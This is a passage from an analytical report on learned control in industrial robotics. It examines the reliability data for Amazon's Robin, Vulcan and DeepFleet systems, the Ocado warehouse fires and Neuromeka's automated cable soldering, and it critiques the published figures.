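A weakness of this method is that the training examples contain the success model's estimates for the moved picks, not real outcomes. If the success model overrates a certain kind of pick, the new model will learn to produce more of that kind. A physical test is therefore essential, and the researchers ran one with a million picks for each method, in test workcells that resemble Robin's, not in working warehouses.

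| Result | Ranking only | Ranking and adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Missed picks | 2.23% | 1.80% |
| No feasible pick | 4.49% | 4.48% |
| More than one parcel picked up | 0.84% | 0.89% |

Missed picks fell by 19 percent. The most common problem, a heap with no feasible pick, hardly changed, because the success model had learned only from picks that robots had carried out. Double picks became slightly more frequent, and Li and colleagues suggest that a tool with a better grip may also pick up more neighbouring parcels. If no pick counts as both missed and double, the two kinds of failure together fell from 3.07 to 2.69 percent, a relative drop of about 12 percent.

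The confidence intervals in the paper are implausibly narrow. The interval for the 2.23 percent rate has no width when rounded to two decimal places, but the standard calculation for a million independent picks gives a margin of about 0.03 percentage points either way. Even with this wider margin, the fall in missed picks and the rise in double picks are both larger than chance would explain.

A missed parcel usually stays on the belt or falls back onto it, so the robot can try again. A parcel that falls off the belt may break or block the workcell, and a person has to retrieve it. The study does not report how often each outcome occurred.

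### Finding space behind elastic bands

Amazon's workers put goods into fabric bins more than 14 billion times a year. Amazon says the bins are about a foot square and hold up to ten items each on average. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot meant to take over much of this work. The targets were to store 300 items an hour, handle 80 percent of the warehouse's stock and operate more than 20 hours a day.

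A person still checks each item for damage first, holds back anything unsuitable, such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor. One person can feed three robots. The items wait in a wall of 32 slots beside each robot. When a shelving unit arrives, the software has up to 52 bins to match the items with.

The first difficulty is seeing into the bins, because semi-transparent elastic bands stretch across the front. The workcell measures depth with pairs of cameras. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and its depth equals the focal length multiplied by the distance between the cameras, divided by the shift. Ordinary stereo software may measure the distance to the bands instead of the goods. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on images of bins with bands, using the shifts for the same bins without bands as the correct answers. They used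 computer-generated images first, then real ones. The average depth error was 1.16 cm, compared with 2.14 cm for a method that used a single camera.

The software then estimates how much room the robot could make by pushing items aside. Suppose a 30 cm bin holds four books, each 5 cm thick. The widest gap may be only 4 cm, but pushing the books together would leave a 10 cm gap. The software calculates both figures and uses the larger. This method works for books but underestimates the space around clothes or soft toys, which compress. That helps explain why the camera-based estimates were 36 mm too low on average.

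If the robot was the last to put something into the bin, the software can better estimate the remaining space by taking the gap the robot measured by pushing and subtracting the width of the item it then inserted. Hudson and colleagues found that these estimates, unlike those from the cameras alone, were almost exactly right on average. Individual estimates still varied nearly as much as the camera estimates, with a standard deviation of 34 mm. A newer model that learns from images and item descriptions reduced the typical error from 4.0 to 2.5 cm on stored data, but the researchers had not yet run it on the robots.

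### Weighing speed against risk

The robot can insert an item directly into free space, or first sweep the existing goods aside with a thin aluminium blade. Successful direct insertions, including a few in which the robot stacked the item on top of others, took 10.9 seconds on average. Successful sweeps took 13.7 seconds. When the robot could not insert an item and had to return it, the attempt took 18 to 20 seconds.

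Hudson and colleagues compare the options by the hourly rate that the robot can expect after each one:

expected rate = p × (N + 1) ÷ (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N ÷ (T + t₀)

Here, N is the number of items stored so far, T is the time spent, p is the estimated chance of success, and t₁ and t₀ are the times a success and a failure would take.

For example, suppose the robot has stored 60 items in 15 minutes, a rate of 240 an hour. With the average times and success rates from Amazon's deployment, a direct insertion would bring the expected rate to 240.5 and a sweep would bring it to 238.5. Sending the shelving unit away and waiting about 6 seconds for the next would bring it to 238.4. An average sweep is therefore barely worth trying and a difficult one is not worth trying, so the software needs to estimate the probability of success, p, for the particular item and bin.

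The formula counts only time, which is a serious limitation. If the robot drops an item, the formula includes the failure and the seconds lost, but not the work of the person who picks the item up. In the deployment, direct insertions that ended in a drop or another defect took 10.2 seconds on average, while those in which the robot kept hold of the item and returned it took 18.2 seconds. By the formula alone, dropping an item would therefore be better than safely giving up. A penalty for defects would correct this.

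A boosted-tree model estimates p, and similar models estimate the times. To train them on a wider range of cases, the software relaxed its margins or selected a random method in up to 5 percent of attempts. The researchers compared this approach with one that always tries the historically most successful method first. In one workcell, the learned approach stored 326 items an hour over 227 shelving units, compared with 307.6 an hour over 695 units for the simpler approach. The researchers describe the gain as about 7 percent, although these figures give 6 percent. Both rates are well above the robots' average in the wider deployment, so other workcells may not gain as much.

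### How force feedback protects the goods

Once the blade is inside the bin, the robot relies mainly on touch. A sensor at the base of the blade measures forces and twisting in every direction. The controller pushes the blade sideways with a set force and keeps it on a planned path in the other directions, correcting the motion 500 times a second. The goods slide together until they resist. The blade's position then shows how much space the robot has made. If the item in the gripper is too wide for that space, the robot returns the item to the wall of slots.

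The gripper's two jaws have small conveyor belts on their inner surfaces, which feed the item into the gap. As the item leaves, the jaws close. If the belts stall, or the jaws stay as far apart as the item is wide, the item has not gone in, and the belts run backwards to pull it out. This takes extra time but usually leaves the goods intact.

The robot is less reliable with soft items, which do not transmit force consistently, and with items 2 mm thick or less. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and fell out. The robot could not detect the problem in time from its force readings. Hudson and colleagues expect that the robot will also need to use its cameras during insertion to prevent such cases. At the time of the study, it used them mainly for planning.

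### The results of 100,000 attempts

Human observers classified the outcomes of the 100,000 most recent attempts in a large Amazon warehouse.

| Outcome | All attempts | Direct insertion or stacking | Sweeping first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Unproductive: item kept and returned | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Defect | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |

Of the 4,830 defects, 3,767 were items that fell to the floor. Another 244 were cases of damage, which occurred in 0.24 percent of all attempts. The remaining 819 included goods sticking out of a bin and bands that did not close properly. Sweeping accounted for a fifth of the attempts but two fifths of the defects.

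In March 2025, the robots stored an average of 224 items an hour, about 8 percent fewer than the 243 that people stored on the same floor. Hudson and colleagues do not give a defect rate for people, so it is unclear whether the robots or the people made more mistakes.

Defects per hour can be estimated from the robots' rate. If the 224 items a robot stores each hour represent 85.86 percent of its attempts, it makes about 261 attempts an hour. At the rates in the table, this produces 12.6 defects an hour, or about one every five minutes. Nearly ten of these are items on the floor, and the robot damages something about once every hour and a half. The estimate is rough because the 100,000 attempts and the March average cover different periods. It also doesn't give the mean time between interventions, since a robot can often continue working with an item on the floor, although someone eventually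 has to pick it up.

One common cause of drops was the robot's failure to open the elastic bands fully, which happened in 4.8 percent of attempts and led to 19 percent of the drops. A trapped band can fling an item back out of the bin. The robot continued these attempts anyway, because 60 percent of them still succeeded and continuing took only 1 to 4 more seconds. The researchers say this practice will have to change before Amazon uses the robots more widely, and they are developing a model to decide when to stop.

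More than a quarter of the damage happened when items hit the floor. Another 14 percent involved books whose pages caught and folded during insertion, and 10 percent involved light boxes that the gripper crushed because it squeezed everything with the same force. Using less force on light items should be easy, but preventing damage to books may be harder because even a slight overlap with a neighbouring item can fold the pages.

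The robots may be more valuable working alongside people than the direct comparison of speeds suggests. People are quick with small items at a comfortable height but slow down when they have to crouch or climb a stepladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving the top rows to robots would make human workers 4.5 percent faster overall. The initial pilot involved six of these robots in Spokane, with plans for another 30 there and a larger deployment in Germany, according to BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines*.

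### Taking out one particular item

Vulcan Pick has to find the item a customer ordered and pull it out of a crowded bin without bringing anything else. Park, Kulick and colleagues, in *Vulcan Pick*, explain why this is harder than lifting things out of a box. Gravity usually holds neighbouring items down when an arm lifts something vertically, but when the arm pulls horizontally, friction can drag them along, and anything that passes the edge of the bin falls. The workcell has a conveyor that moves up and down to catch items just below each bin.

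Amazon tries to avoid sending the robot requests it cannot handle. Imaging stations already photograph the bins to check stock, and learned models use these photographs to judge whether the robot could pick the requested item. The models must be able to identify the item, and it must be unobstructed, have a surface that a suction cup can hold, and have enough room to be lifted over the lip of the bin and past the metal frame. People handle the requests that fail this screening. In more than 60 percent of requests before Amazon introduced the screening, the robot could not find a workable pick.

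When a shelving unit reaches Vulcan Pick, one arm hooks the bands out of the way and another photographs the bin with a depth camera. Neural networks outline each item and compare it with reference pictures to find the right item. The software generates about 1,000 possible picks per item and ranks them by criteria that engineers wrote by hand, whereas Robin's ranking is learned.

While the robot pulls an item from the bin, the camera tracks every item in the bin ten times a second. If the suction cup loses its hold, the software calculates a new pick from the item's new position. If a neighbouring item starts to come out, the robot stops and puts it back.

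Amazon tested the system at one station in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025, for about six hours each weekday. The system received more than 12,000 requests, and the detailed results cover the 6,561 assigned from January to March.

| What happened | Requests | Share of assigned requests |
|---|---|---|
| Item extracted correctly | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot tried to extract the item and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
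| Robot opened the bands but found no workable pick | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Robot tried to open the bands and failed | 93 | 1.4% |
| Robot found no safe way to open the bands | 24 | 0.4% |
| System fault | 41 | 0.6% |

The robot completed 4,690 of 5,157 attempted extractions, an attempt success rate of 90.9 percent. Its request completion rate was only 71.5 percent, mostly because it declined so many requests. That rate excludes requests that the initial screening had already sent to people. Park and colleagues say the system can handle up to 80 percent of customer requests. If the screening passed exactly that share, the robot would complete about 57 of every 100 customer requests.

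Most failed extractions did little harm. In 308 cases, the robot didn't get the item out. More than one item came out in 121 cases, 20 items missed the conveyor, 16 were the wrong item and 7 were damaged. These categories add up to 472, slightly more than the number of failed extractions, so a few probably fell into two categories. Around 3 percent of attempts therefore left a mistake for someone to correct, compared with nearly 5 percent for Vulcan Stow. The screening may explain part of the difference.

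Tracking the items during the pull allowed corrections that rescued 243 of the 5,157 attempts, about a third of the 710 that would otherwise have failed. Without those corrections, 4,447 attempts, or 86 percent, would have succeeded. Retrying each failure once would have raised that rate to 98 percent if the retries were independent, but a narrow front surface or a tight fit under the top of the bin is still there on the next try.

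The researchers have also tried replacing the hand-written motions with controllers trained in simulation. In tests on real robots, these controllers succeeded about as often as the hand-written motions and recovered from some near-failures. But engineers have to retrain a learned controller to fix a fault, whereas they can often find and fix one directly in a written program.

### What a declined request costs

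By the time Vulcan Pick declines a request, a mobile robot has already brought the shelving unit to its workcell. The workcell then has to release the unit, and a mobile robot takes it to a station where a person picks the item. If the software had assigned the request to a person at the start, one trip would have been enough.

Declined requests in the trial could have caused up to 19 extra trips for every 100 requests assigned. If every unfinished request needed another trip, the total would be about 29, or two for every five items the robot extracted. The real number was probably lower, because one visit can serve several orders and some of the units may have been going to a manual station anyway. Park and colleagues do not report the number of trips, but they warn that moving shelving units between stations could cause congestion. 虎嗅网 also notes that robots meant to reduce walking may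 have to carry the same shelves twice.

Stricter screening would reduce the extra trips but leave more items to people, including some that the robot could have picked. How strict it should be depends on the cost of a trip compared with the cost of a person's time, and Amazon has published neither. More accurate predictions would reduce both the extra trips and the work left to people, so the researchers want to improve them.

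Declining a request does less harm than sending a customer the wrong item, so making the robot attempt every request would be a poor way to raise the completion rate.

### Blue Jay and the limits of the public evidence

Amazon has released much less information about its other arms. Blue Jay, the multi-arm system that the company withdrew in early 2026, combined the work of three robotic stations in one. It took just over a year to develop, while earlier systems had taken three or more. Greenawalt wrote that at a test site in South Carolina it could already handle about 75 percent of the item types Amazon stores. Like the product count for Sparrow, this figure measures the range of items the system can handle, not how often it handles them successfully.

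Amazon took Blue Jay out of service at the end of January 2026, according to heise online's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service*. The article cites Business Insider, whose sources blamed complicated manufacturing, high costs and operational problems. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* also reports that the system did not fit well into the warehouse's workflow. Amazon had planned Blue Jay for large automated sites, but was moving towards smaller ones that it could rearrange. The company later called Blue Jay a prototype, though TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* points out that it had not made this clear at the launch. Amazon moved the staff to other robotics projects. These reports contain no failure rates, so they don't show that Blue Jay was less reliable than Robin or Vulcan.

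The Sparrow and Cardinal arms are still in use, but BTW Media found no published success rates for either. It cites an Associated Press report that 70 percent of the items at a Nashville warehouse were passing through a system that uses Cardinal and the mobile robot Proteus. This figure shows that the system can handle most of a warehouse's items, but not how often people had to help.

Independent production data are also scarce. Amazon designs and operates these robots and measures their performance itself. Other suppliers disclose mainly commercial figures. For example, AutoStore, which sells automated storage systems, reported more than 1,950 installations by the end of 2025, according to BTW Media. These figures show demand for the equipment but not how often it fails.

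The 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge provides an older public comparison. Outside teams built robots to pick 10 of 32 items from a container and put them into boxes, and they saw half of the items only 45 minutes before each run. Park and colleagues report that the winning robot succeeded in 72 percent of its grasps and took about 30 seconds per attempt. Vulcan Pick's 90.9 percent is higher and comes from real orders, but screening had already removed many of the difficult items.

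## Routing fleets of mobile robots

A picking arm such as Vulcan Pick can work only as fast as mobile robots bring it shelving units, and every request it declines may require another trip. The largest warehouse floors have thousands of these robots. Conventional software plans their paths and keeps them apart, while learned models forecast where traffic will build up, so a bad forecast normally causes a delay rather than a collision.

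### Maps, paths and reservations

The software represents the floor as a grid of cells, usually with room for one robot each, and a list of permitted moves between neighbouring cells. Together these form a graph, which is directed because some lanes are one-way. Each cell has a purpose, such as storage, travel, charging or queueing at a station. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, lists a robot's possible actions as driving forward some number of cells, turning, loading or unloading, and waiting. The robots find their position by reading coded markers on the floor.

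A central system assigns each robot a task and plans its path. The traditional method is a search called A*, according to Amazon researchers Yu and Wolf in *Congestion Prediction for Large Fleets of Mobile Robots*. The search extends partial paths outward from the robot, counting the time each move would take on an empty floor. It always continues the path with the lowest estimated total time, which is the time used so far plus an optimistic estimate of the time remaining, until one path reaches the goal. A* plans for one robot at a time and ignores the others. Planning all the paths together would be better in principle, but Yu and Wolf consider it infeasible in real time for a fleet of about a thousand robots.

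Paths planned separately will cross, so robots must reserve cells before entering them. A robot waits if another has reserved a cell on its next stretch. Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells warehouse technology, uses a similar rule for robots that run on top of a dense grid of stored goods. Its control system clears each robot to move to a particular square, and the robot reports that the square is free when it leaves. Ingenia's *Hives of activity* describes this as a way to prevent collisions even when a robot breaks down without warning.

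Reservations can prevent collisions and still allow jams. If four robots stand in a ring and each is waiting for the cell in front of it, none can move. Reservations also cover only objects in the central system's records, which don't include a bottle that has just fallen off a shelf, so robots need their own sensors. Amazon's Hercules has a three-dimensional camera that distinguishes people, shelving units and other robots, according to btw.media.

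### Forecasting delay

Travel times on an empty floor are poor estimates of travel times on a busy one. Simulating every robot gives accurate times only for a short period, because small timing differences grow at each junction. Yu and Wolf think it futile to predict individual positions this way more than several seconds ahead, so they trained a neural network to predict delay, the extra time robots spend at a cell compared with free movement.

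The network predicts the total delay at every cell for each of the next six ten-second periods. Its inputs are a record of where robots have recently been held up and a forecast based on their planned paths. To make the forecast, the software projects each robot along its path as if it were alone, spreading its expected position over more cells for times further ahead. It then adds up these projections to estimate how many robots are likely to need each cell at each moment. Where the estimate is above one, some of them will probably have to wait.

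The path planner then adds the predicted delay to each cell's travel time, using the forecast for the period in which the robot would arrive there. In an invented example, the direct route takes 40 seconds on an empty floor but crosses a junction with a forecast delay of 15 seconds, and a detour takes 48 seconds with no delay. The modified planner picks the detour because the delay brings the direct route to 55 seconds, while the ordinary planner would still pick the direct route.

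Yu and Wolf tested this in simulations of two parcel-sorting floors, with 810 and 850 robots and real package data. Throughput rose by 4.4 percent on average compared with planning without predictions. The typical error in estimated travel times fell by 48.6 percent in their paper, though Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* gives the improvement as 30 to 40 percent. The throughput test is more informative than a comparison with stored data because it includes the effects of robots acting on the forecasts, which can make those forecasts wrong. If every robot avoids the same junction, for example, the detour fills up.

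Other researchers use learning at different points in the planning. *CAMETA* (2025) generates several routes for a robot, predicts how each would change the whole fleet's arrival times, and selects the one that minimises overall travel time. MIT Civil and Environmental Engineering's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a 2026 system in which a neural network decides which robots should have priority and an established algorithm does the rest of the planning. Its developers trained the network by reinforcement learning in simulation.

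### What the DeepFleet test measured

Amazon trains its DeepFleet models to predict what robots will do next from what they have just done, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, simulating the robots instead is impractical because planning for the fleet already uses all the available computing time.

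The researchers built four kinds of model and tested them on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors, which they had kept out of the training set. Each model predicted 60 seconds of movement by repeatedly feeding its own predictions back in.

| Model | What it uses | Parameters | Training data | Position error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot's recent actions and nearest surroundings | 97 million | 5 million robot-hours | 8.68 m | 3.40% |
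| Robot-floor | Each robot's recent actions and the whole floor | 840 million | 700,000 robot-hours | 16.11 m | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor, treated as an image | 900 million | 3 million robot-hours | 25.02 m | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | The whole floor, treated as connected cells | 13 million | 2 million robot-hours | 10.75 m | 14.22% |

Position error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths after dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to match them as closely as possible. A predicted path that follows the right route slightly late therefore has a low error. The researchers scored the timing of loading and unloading separately, and the robot-floor model did best on that measure, with less than half the robot-centric model's error.

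The congestion measure starts from the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

delay share = (actual travel time − travel time without interference) ÷ actual travel time

The error is the relative difference between the predicted and actual shares of time that robots lost. If robots lost 10 percent of their time, an error of 3.4 percent would mean a forecast of about 9.7 or 10.3 percent, and the image-floor model's error would mean one of nearly 29 percent. That model's predictions sometimes showed robots jumping large distances from one second to the next.

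The researchers conclude that showing every robot the entire floor uses a model's capacity inefficiently. The graph-floor model's result supports this, since it ranked second in predicting position with only 13 million parameters. But the models also differed in size and training data, and the robot-centric model had about seven times as much data as the robot-floor model, so the test can't isolate the effect of design. The published results also compare the models only with one another. Comparing them with a simple forecast, such as one that assumes recent delays will continue, would have shown how much the learning adds.

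Training error fell as the researchers enlarged the robot-centric and graph-floor models and gave them more data. They extrapolate from the graph-floor results that a model with about a billion parameters should train on some 6.6 million recorded floor episodes. They have not shown that such a model would move goods faster.

### The 10 percent claim

In June 2025, Amazon said that its DeepFleet model "will improve" the robot fleet's travel efficiency by 10 percent. Amazon Science later stated the gain in the present tense and said that DeepFleet could already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion. In the same article, however, it described congestion prediction as the initial use and assigning robots to tasks as a longer-term goal. In the August 2025 technical paper, the researchers were still working on applications in the warehouses.

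The paper contains no measurement of travel efficiency, and Amazon Science gives no baseline for the 10 percent. As btw.media points out, Amazon has not published a controlled comparison. It could run one by switching the forecasts on and off on alternate days on the same floors, then comparing completed trips and idle time at the stations. Amazon has already run a test of similar quality for Robin's grasp ranking. Until it publishes a controlled comparison for DeepFleet, the evidence shows that the models can predict traffic a minute ahead, and the 10 percent remains a company claim.

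### How a fallen item slows a whole floor

Better routing cannot remove fallen goods, spills or dirt from a warehouse floor. Stinson (2019) studied these problems in *Floor Health Predictive Support for Highly Automated Distribution Centers*, an MIT thesis project with Amazon Robotics. Goods slip past the elastic bands on moving shelving units and land on the floor, where robots run over them and stop working. Spills are worse because robots spread the liquid on their wheels, which can disable several more before anyone notices. Dirt can also make the floor markers unreadable.

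When a person has to walk in to fix a fault, they must first bar robots from every cell along their path for safety. This closure can do more harm than the fault. A robot that breaks down deep in the storage area may block only one little-used cell, but reaching it means closing a path across the busy lanes at the edge. Other robots take longer routes around the closure, queues form, and workers at the stations run out of shelves to pick from. Stinson describes two employees who entered from opposite sides to fix different problems, and whose closed paths met in the middle and cut the floor in half.

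To measure the effect, Stinson took real combinations of faults and closures from four warehouses and replayed them in Amazon's simulator, with a fault-free floor for comparison. About 600 runs produced 300 usable results, because the simulator depended on live services that sometimes failed. The model Stinson chose was a simple linear one:

loss of throughput = 2.1% + 1.42 × share of travel cells blocked + 0.72 × share of queue cells blocked

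If 5 percent of travel cells and 10 percent of queue cells were blocked, the floor would lose about 16 percent of its throughput. The formula explained 69 percent of the variation between runs, compared with 61 percent for a count of blocked cells regardless of type. Stinson disguised the data and adjusted formulas to protect Amazon's confidential information, so the numbers illustrate the pattern but are not reliable estimates for a real site.

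Stinson proposed using the formula to warn staff early. In eight past incidents, an alert based on it would have come 26 to 122 minutes before the warehouse reported a problem. The thesis states an average of 61.8 minutes, but the eight listed times average 77. Dividing their sum by ten gives 61.8, so either two incidents are missing from the list or the division is wrong.

All eight incidents became serious, so they cannot show how often the alert would give a false alarm. Planned cleaning, for example, closes large areas and raises the score without leaving workers idle. The score was also much less predictive than in simulation. On live data, it explained only 24 percent of the variation in idle time from causes associated with floor problems.

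The most useful finding may be that staff should sometimes wait to clear a fault. Amazon usually cleared every fault as fast as possible, and its measures rewarded speed. Stinson suggested ranking faults by their effect on traffic and leaving some until a break, when a closure would be less disruptive. Amlani later took up the same problem in *Floor entry task prioritization for highly automated fulfillment centers*.

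### The Ocado fires

In Ocado's warehouses, the robots run above the goods and people cannot walk among them. The site at Andover, in southern England, had two grids, each about 120 m long, 80 m wide and 6 m high. This layout saves space, but it packs combustible material densely and leaves no aisles for firefighters.

At 01:41 on 5 February 2019, electrical arcing while a robot was charging started a fire at an Ocado warehouse. According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), the air-sampling detectors failed to detect the fire, and an engineer saw it at 02:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after ignition.

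Ocado at first believed that firefighters had contained the fire at its Andover warehouse to a corner of the grid, but it spread that night and brought down part of the roof, the company told investors in *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019). Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked over four days, and the building was a total loss. In Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), the chief fire officer named the late call and the sprinkler shutdown as contributing factors. The fire cost Ocado about £100 million, and about 370 workers lost their jobs, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire*.

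Ocado, investigating with its insurers and the fire service, traced the fault to an early type of charging unit, which set fire to a robot's plastic lid. Euronews (2019) reported that the company had removed the lids and added smoke detectors, and planned to add heat sensors. Neither the official reports nor Ocado's account names control software, learned or otherwise, as a cause.

The fire at Erith, in south-east London, began on 16 July 2021 after three robots collided on the grid. About 800 staff left before firefighters arrived. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the brigade was called at 12:42, sent around 100 firefighters and had the fire under control by 02:17, more than 13 hours later. This time the sprinklers worked and the damage covered less than 1 percent of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment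 Centre* (2021). The site was operating again two days later. Ocado credits fire-containment measures, many introduced after its 2019 safety review. That is plausible, but Erith also differed from Andover in its prompt evacuation and working sprinklers.

Ocado did not explain in its statement why the robots collided, as Digital Trends noted at the time. The clearance system should have kept them apart. A robot might have overrun its square or reported the wrong position, or the software might have cleared two robots for the same square. No public account identifies learned software as a cause at Erith, but nobody outside the company can rule it out without an explanation.

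## Learned controllers for precise assembly

A robot that inserts a connector often has to place it more accurately than its cameras can locate the hole, whereas a warehouse arm can usually set a parcel down a centimetre off target without trouble. Learned controllers for assembly start from a rough estimate of the hole's position and correct it as the robot moves, using images, contact forces or both. On Neuromeka's motor line, such controllers produced 322 good cable joints out of 324. Laboratory systems have managed much tighter fits, but robots that assemble products from several parts still need help in many runs.

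### Why insertion is hard

Clearance is the gap between a part and its hole. It was 0.3 to 0.6 mm on the Neuromeka line and is as small as 0.02 mm in some laboratory tests. If a camera locates a hole to within 1 mm and the clearance is 0.1 mm, the part will almost always land on the rim. A stiff arm then keeps driving towards its commanded position, so the force rises until the part tilts, jams or breaks.

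Compliant control limits this force by making the arm behave like a damped spring:

force = stiffness × (commanded position − actual position) − damping × velocity

In *Fabrica*, Tian, Jacob and colleagues (2025) set the stiffness to 400 newtons per metre along the direction of insertion. At that stiffness, a part that stops 5 mm short of its commanded position presses on the rim with 2 newtons, about the weight of a 200 g object.

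Compliance makes contact safer, but the robot still has to find out which way to move. Engineers traditionally program it to search, for example in a spiral around the expected position, until the part drops in. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *InsertAnything* that for each task, someone has to choose the search direction, the alignment movements and when to push. They propose to have the robot learn these choices instead.

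Flexible parts add another problem because the gripper's position does not give the position of the part's tip. The gripper holds a cable some way from the tip, and any contact bends the cable further. Kim and colleagues also found that a stuck cable looked almost the same as an inserted one in their low-resolution images.

### How the Neuromeka controllers work

The cell uses learned visual servoing to pick up each motor. The gripper must grip each one so that the three holes in the circuit board face the wrist camera in nearly the same orientation every time, because this leaves less variation for the later steps to handle.

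To record training data, an engineer moves the gripper to the correct pose and then steers it around the motor at random, while a computer stores an image and a pose at each moment. Software then calculates the movement that would return the gripper from each recorded pose to the first, correct one. These movements serve as the correct answers for the corresponding images during training, so nobody has to demonstrate a complete approach. Eight recordings, about 8 minutes in total, provided enough training data.

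In operation, the software blacks out everything in the image except one motor. The arm makes the correction that the network outputs, and repeats the process until the correction is smaller than 5 mm and half a degree. It then descends to a fixed height and closes the gripper. A 5 mm threshold is far too coarse for insertion, so the next controller has to handle the remaining error.

That controller uses imitation learning and predicts a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, instead of one movement at a time. In the Neuromeka cell, a chunk contains ten movements at a rate of 20 per second, and the robot carries out five before the network predicts again. Small errors have fewer chances to build up because the network predicts less often, but the robot also reacts to new images less often.

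The network receives the position of the target hole in two camera views, a small crop around the hole from each view, and the position of the gripper, but not the whole camera image. One controller can therefore work for all three holes, and solder or scorch marks elsewhere on the board are less likely to cause errors. A similar controller guides the soldering iron.

Each network also estimates the probability that its task is complete. Kim and colleagues trained this estimate by labelling the last 0.4 seconds of every demonstration as successful. When the estimate exceeds 95 percent, the state machine moves to the next step.

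Because the cameras can miss a stuck cable, a load cell under the motor measures the insertion force. If the force is too high, the robot lifts the cable by a random distance between 2.5 and 4 mm and tries again. Varying the distance makes the robot less likely to repeat the same failure. If the insertion still takes too long, the robot throws the cable away and picks up a new one. This happened in 0.9 percent of operations, or about three times during the production run.

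### The production run

Kim and colleagues ran the cell on a live production line at Neuromeka's factory in Pohang, South Korea, where it made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes of running time.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct cable joints | 322 of 324 (99.4%) |
| Motors with all three joints correct | 106 of 108 (98.1%) |
| Robot's time per motor, without safety pauses | 159 s |
| Running time divided by motors made | 172 s |
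| Experienced worker's time per motor | 141 s |
| Unplanned stoppages | 3 |

The motors went through the factory's usual quality tests. Inspectors loaded the soldered cables with 2.5 kg for a minute and measured the electrical resistance between each pair.

In both faults, the cable tip caught on the edge of the hole, bent as the arm pushed down, then snapped into the hole and vibrated. For a moment it was fully inserted, and the estimated probability of success passed the threshold, so the state machine ended the insertion. The cable then settled partway out and later came loose. The robot's success signal did not detect either fault, but a worker found both during quality control and repaired each in about 47 seconds. After the run, Kim and colleagues changed the software so that the estimate must stay above the threshold for half a second.

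The 99.4 percent figure is the pass rate for joints, although the paper's abstract calls it a pass rate on product-level tests. Both faults involved the black cable, and each motor has only one such cable, so two motors were faulty. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 97.8 to 99.9 percent for joints and 93.5 to 99.8 percent for motors. At the lower end of the motor interval, about one motor in 15 would need repair.

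The running time excludes the three stoppages, one when solder jammed in the feeder and two when the operator forgot to load cables. The mean time between interventions was about 103 minutes, not counting the routine loading and unloading that a worker did every 12 to 15 minutes. Three events are too few for a good estimate, and the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 35 minutes to more than 8 hours.

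A five-hour run is too short to show how the cell performs with a worn soldering tip or a new batch of circuit boards. The researchers' employer also owns the factory, so a run at a customer's site would be a stronger test. The researchers reproduced the process on a different robot as a demonstration, but did not measure its reliability.

### Speed, labour and development time

The robot's 159 seconds leave out the times when it slowed or stopped because its safety monitor detected a person. The workers' 141 seconds, based on 37 measurements of three people, leave out rest breaks. Kim and colleagues assume a 10-minute break in every hour to satisfy Korean law. This raises the workers' average to 169 seconds per motor, compared with 172 for the robot in the actual run. By this calculation, a worker and the robot would finish almost the same number of motors in a shift.

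Most of the benefit would come from the operator doing other work while the robot solders. Previously, one operator ran the machine that dips the circuit boards, soldered the cables and tested the motors, one after another, which took 319 seconds per motor. Kim and colleagues estimate that the stage would take 160 to 176 seconds if the robot soldered while the operator did the rest. Dipping and testing take 156 seconds, so if both need the operator's full attention, only 4 to 20 seconds per motor remain for loading the cell and fixing problems. The researchers estimate that the output of the whole factory process would increase by about 5 percent.

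The task controllers needed impressively little training data, about 41 minutes of recordings in total and no more than 20 minutes for any single task. But development and installation took more than a year. Much of that time went into dividing the job into steps and deciding which inputs each network should receive, and a factory with a different product would probably have to repeat some of this work.

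The evidence that the robot solders more neatly than people is weak. Fifty participants, who were company employees judging by the paper's acknowledgements, looked at six motors and picked the two with the best-looking joints. The robot had soldered two of the six, and these received 78 percent of the votes. Kim and colleagues calculate that random choices would almost never produce this result, but that shows only that the participants agreed about these motors. If the robot and the workers were equally good, the robot's two motors would still be the best-looking pair one time in 15.

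### Comparison with other controllers

In separate tests, Kim and colleagues compared several ways of controlling the same hardware, with 150 trials per task. Their own controllers succeeded more than 99 percent of the time at grasping, insertion and guiding the soldering iron. That is at most one failure per task, so the true success rate could be as low as 96 percent. The soldering trials tested only whether the tip reached the right place, not the quality of the joint.

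The most informative comparison was with the same kind of imitation network, trained on the same recordings but with full camera images. This network succeeded less often and needed more retries during insertion. Since the network and data were essentially the same, the improvement seems to come from the cropped images and hole positions that the engineers chose to provide.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5, a publicly available vision-language-action model. On insertion, both π0.5 and the full-image imitation network did worse than conventional vision software. Both could grasp a motor, but often at the wrong angle. In another test, the researchers trained controllers with only ten demonstrations at one hole, then tested them on a different one. Neuromeka's controller guided the iron closer to the new target than the others, and changing the written instruction had no effect on π0.5.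 More training data might have helped π0.5 considerably, so the result applies mainly to jobs for which a factory can record only a few minutes of demonstrations.

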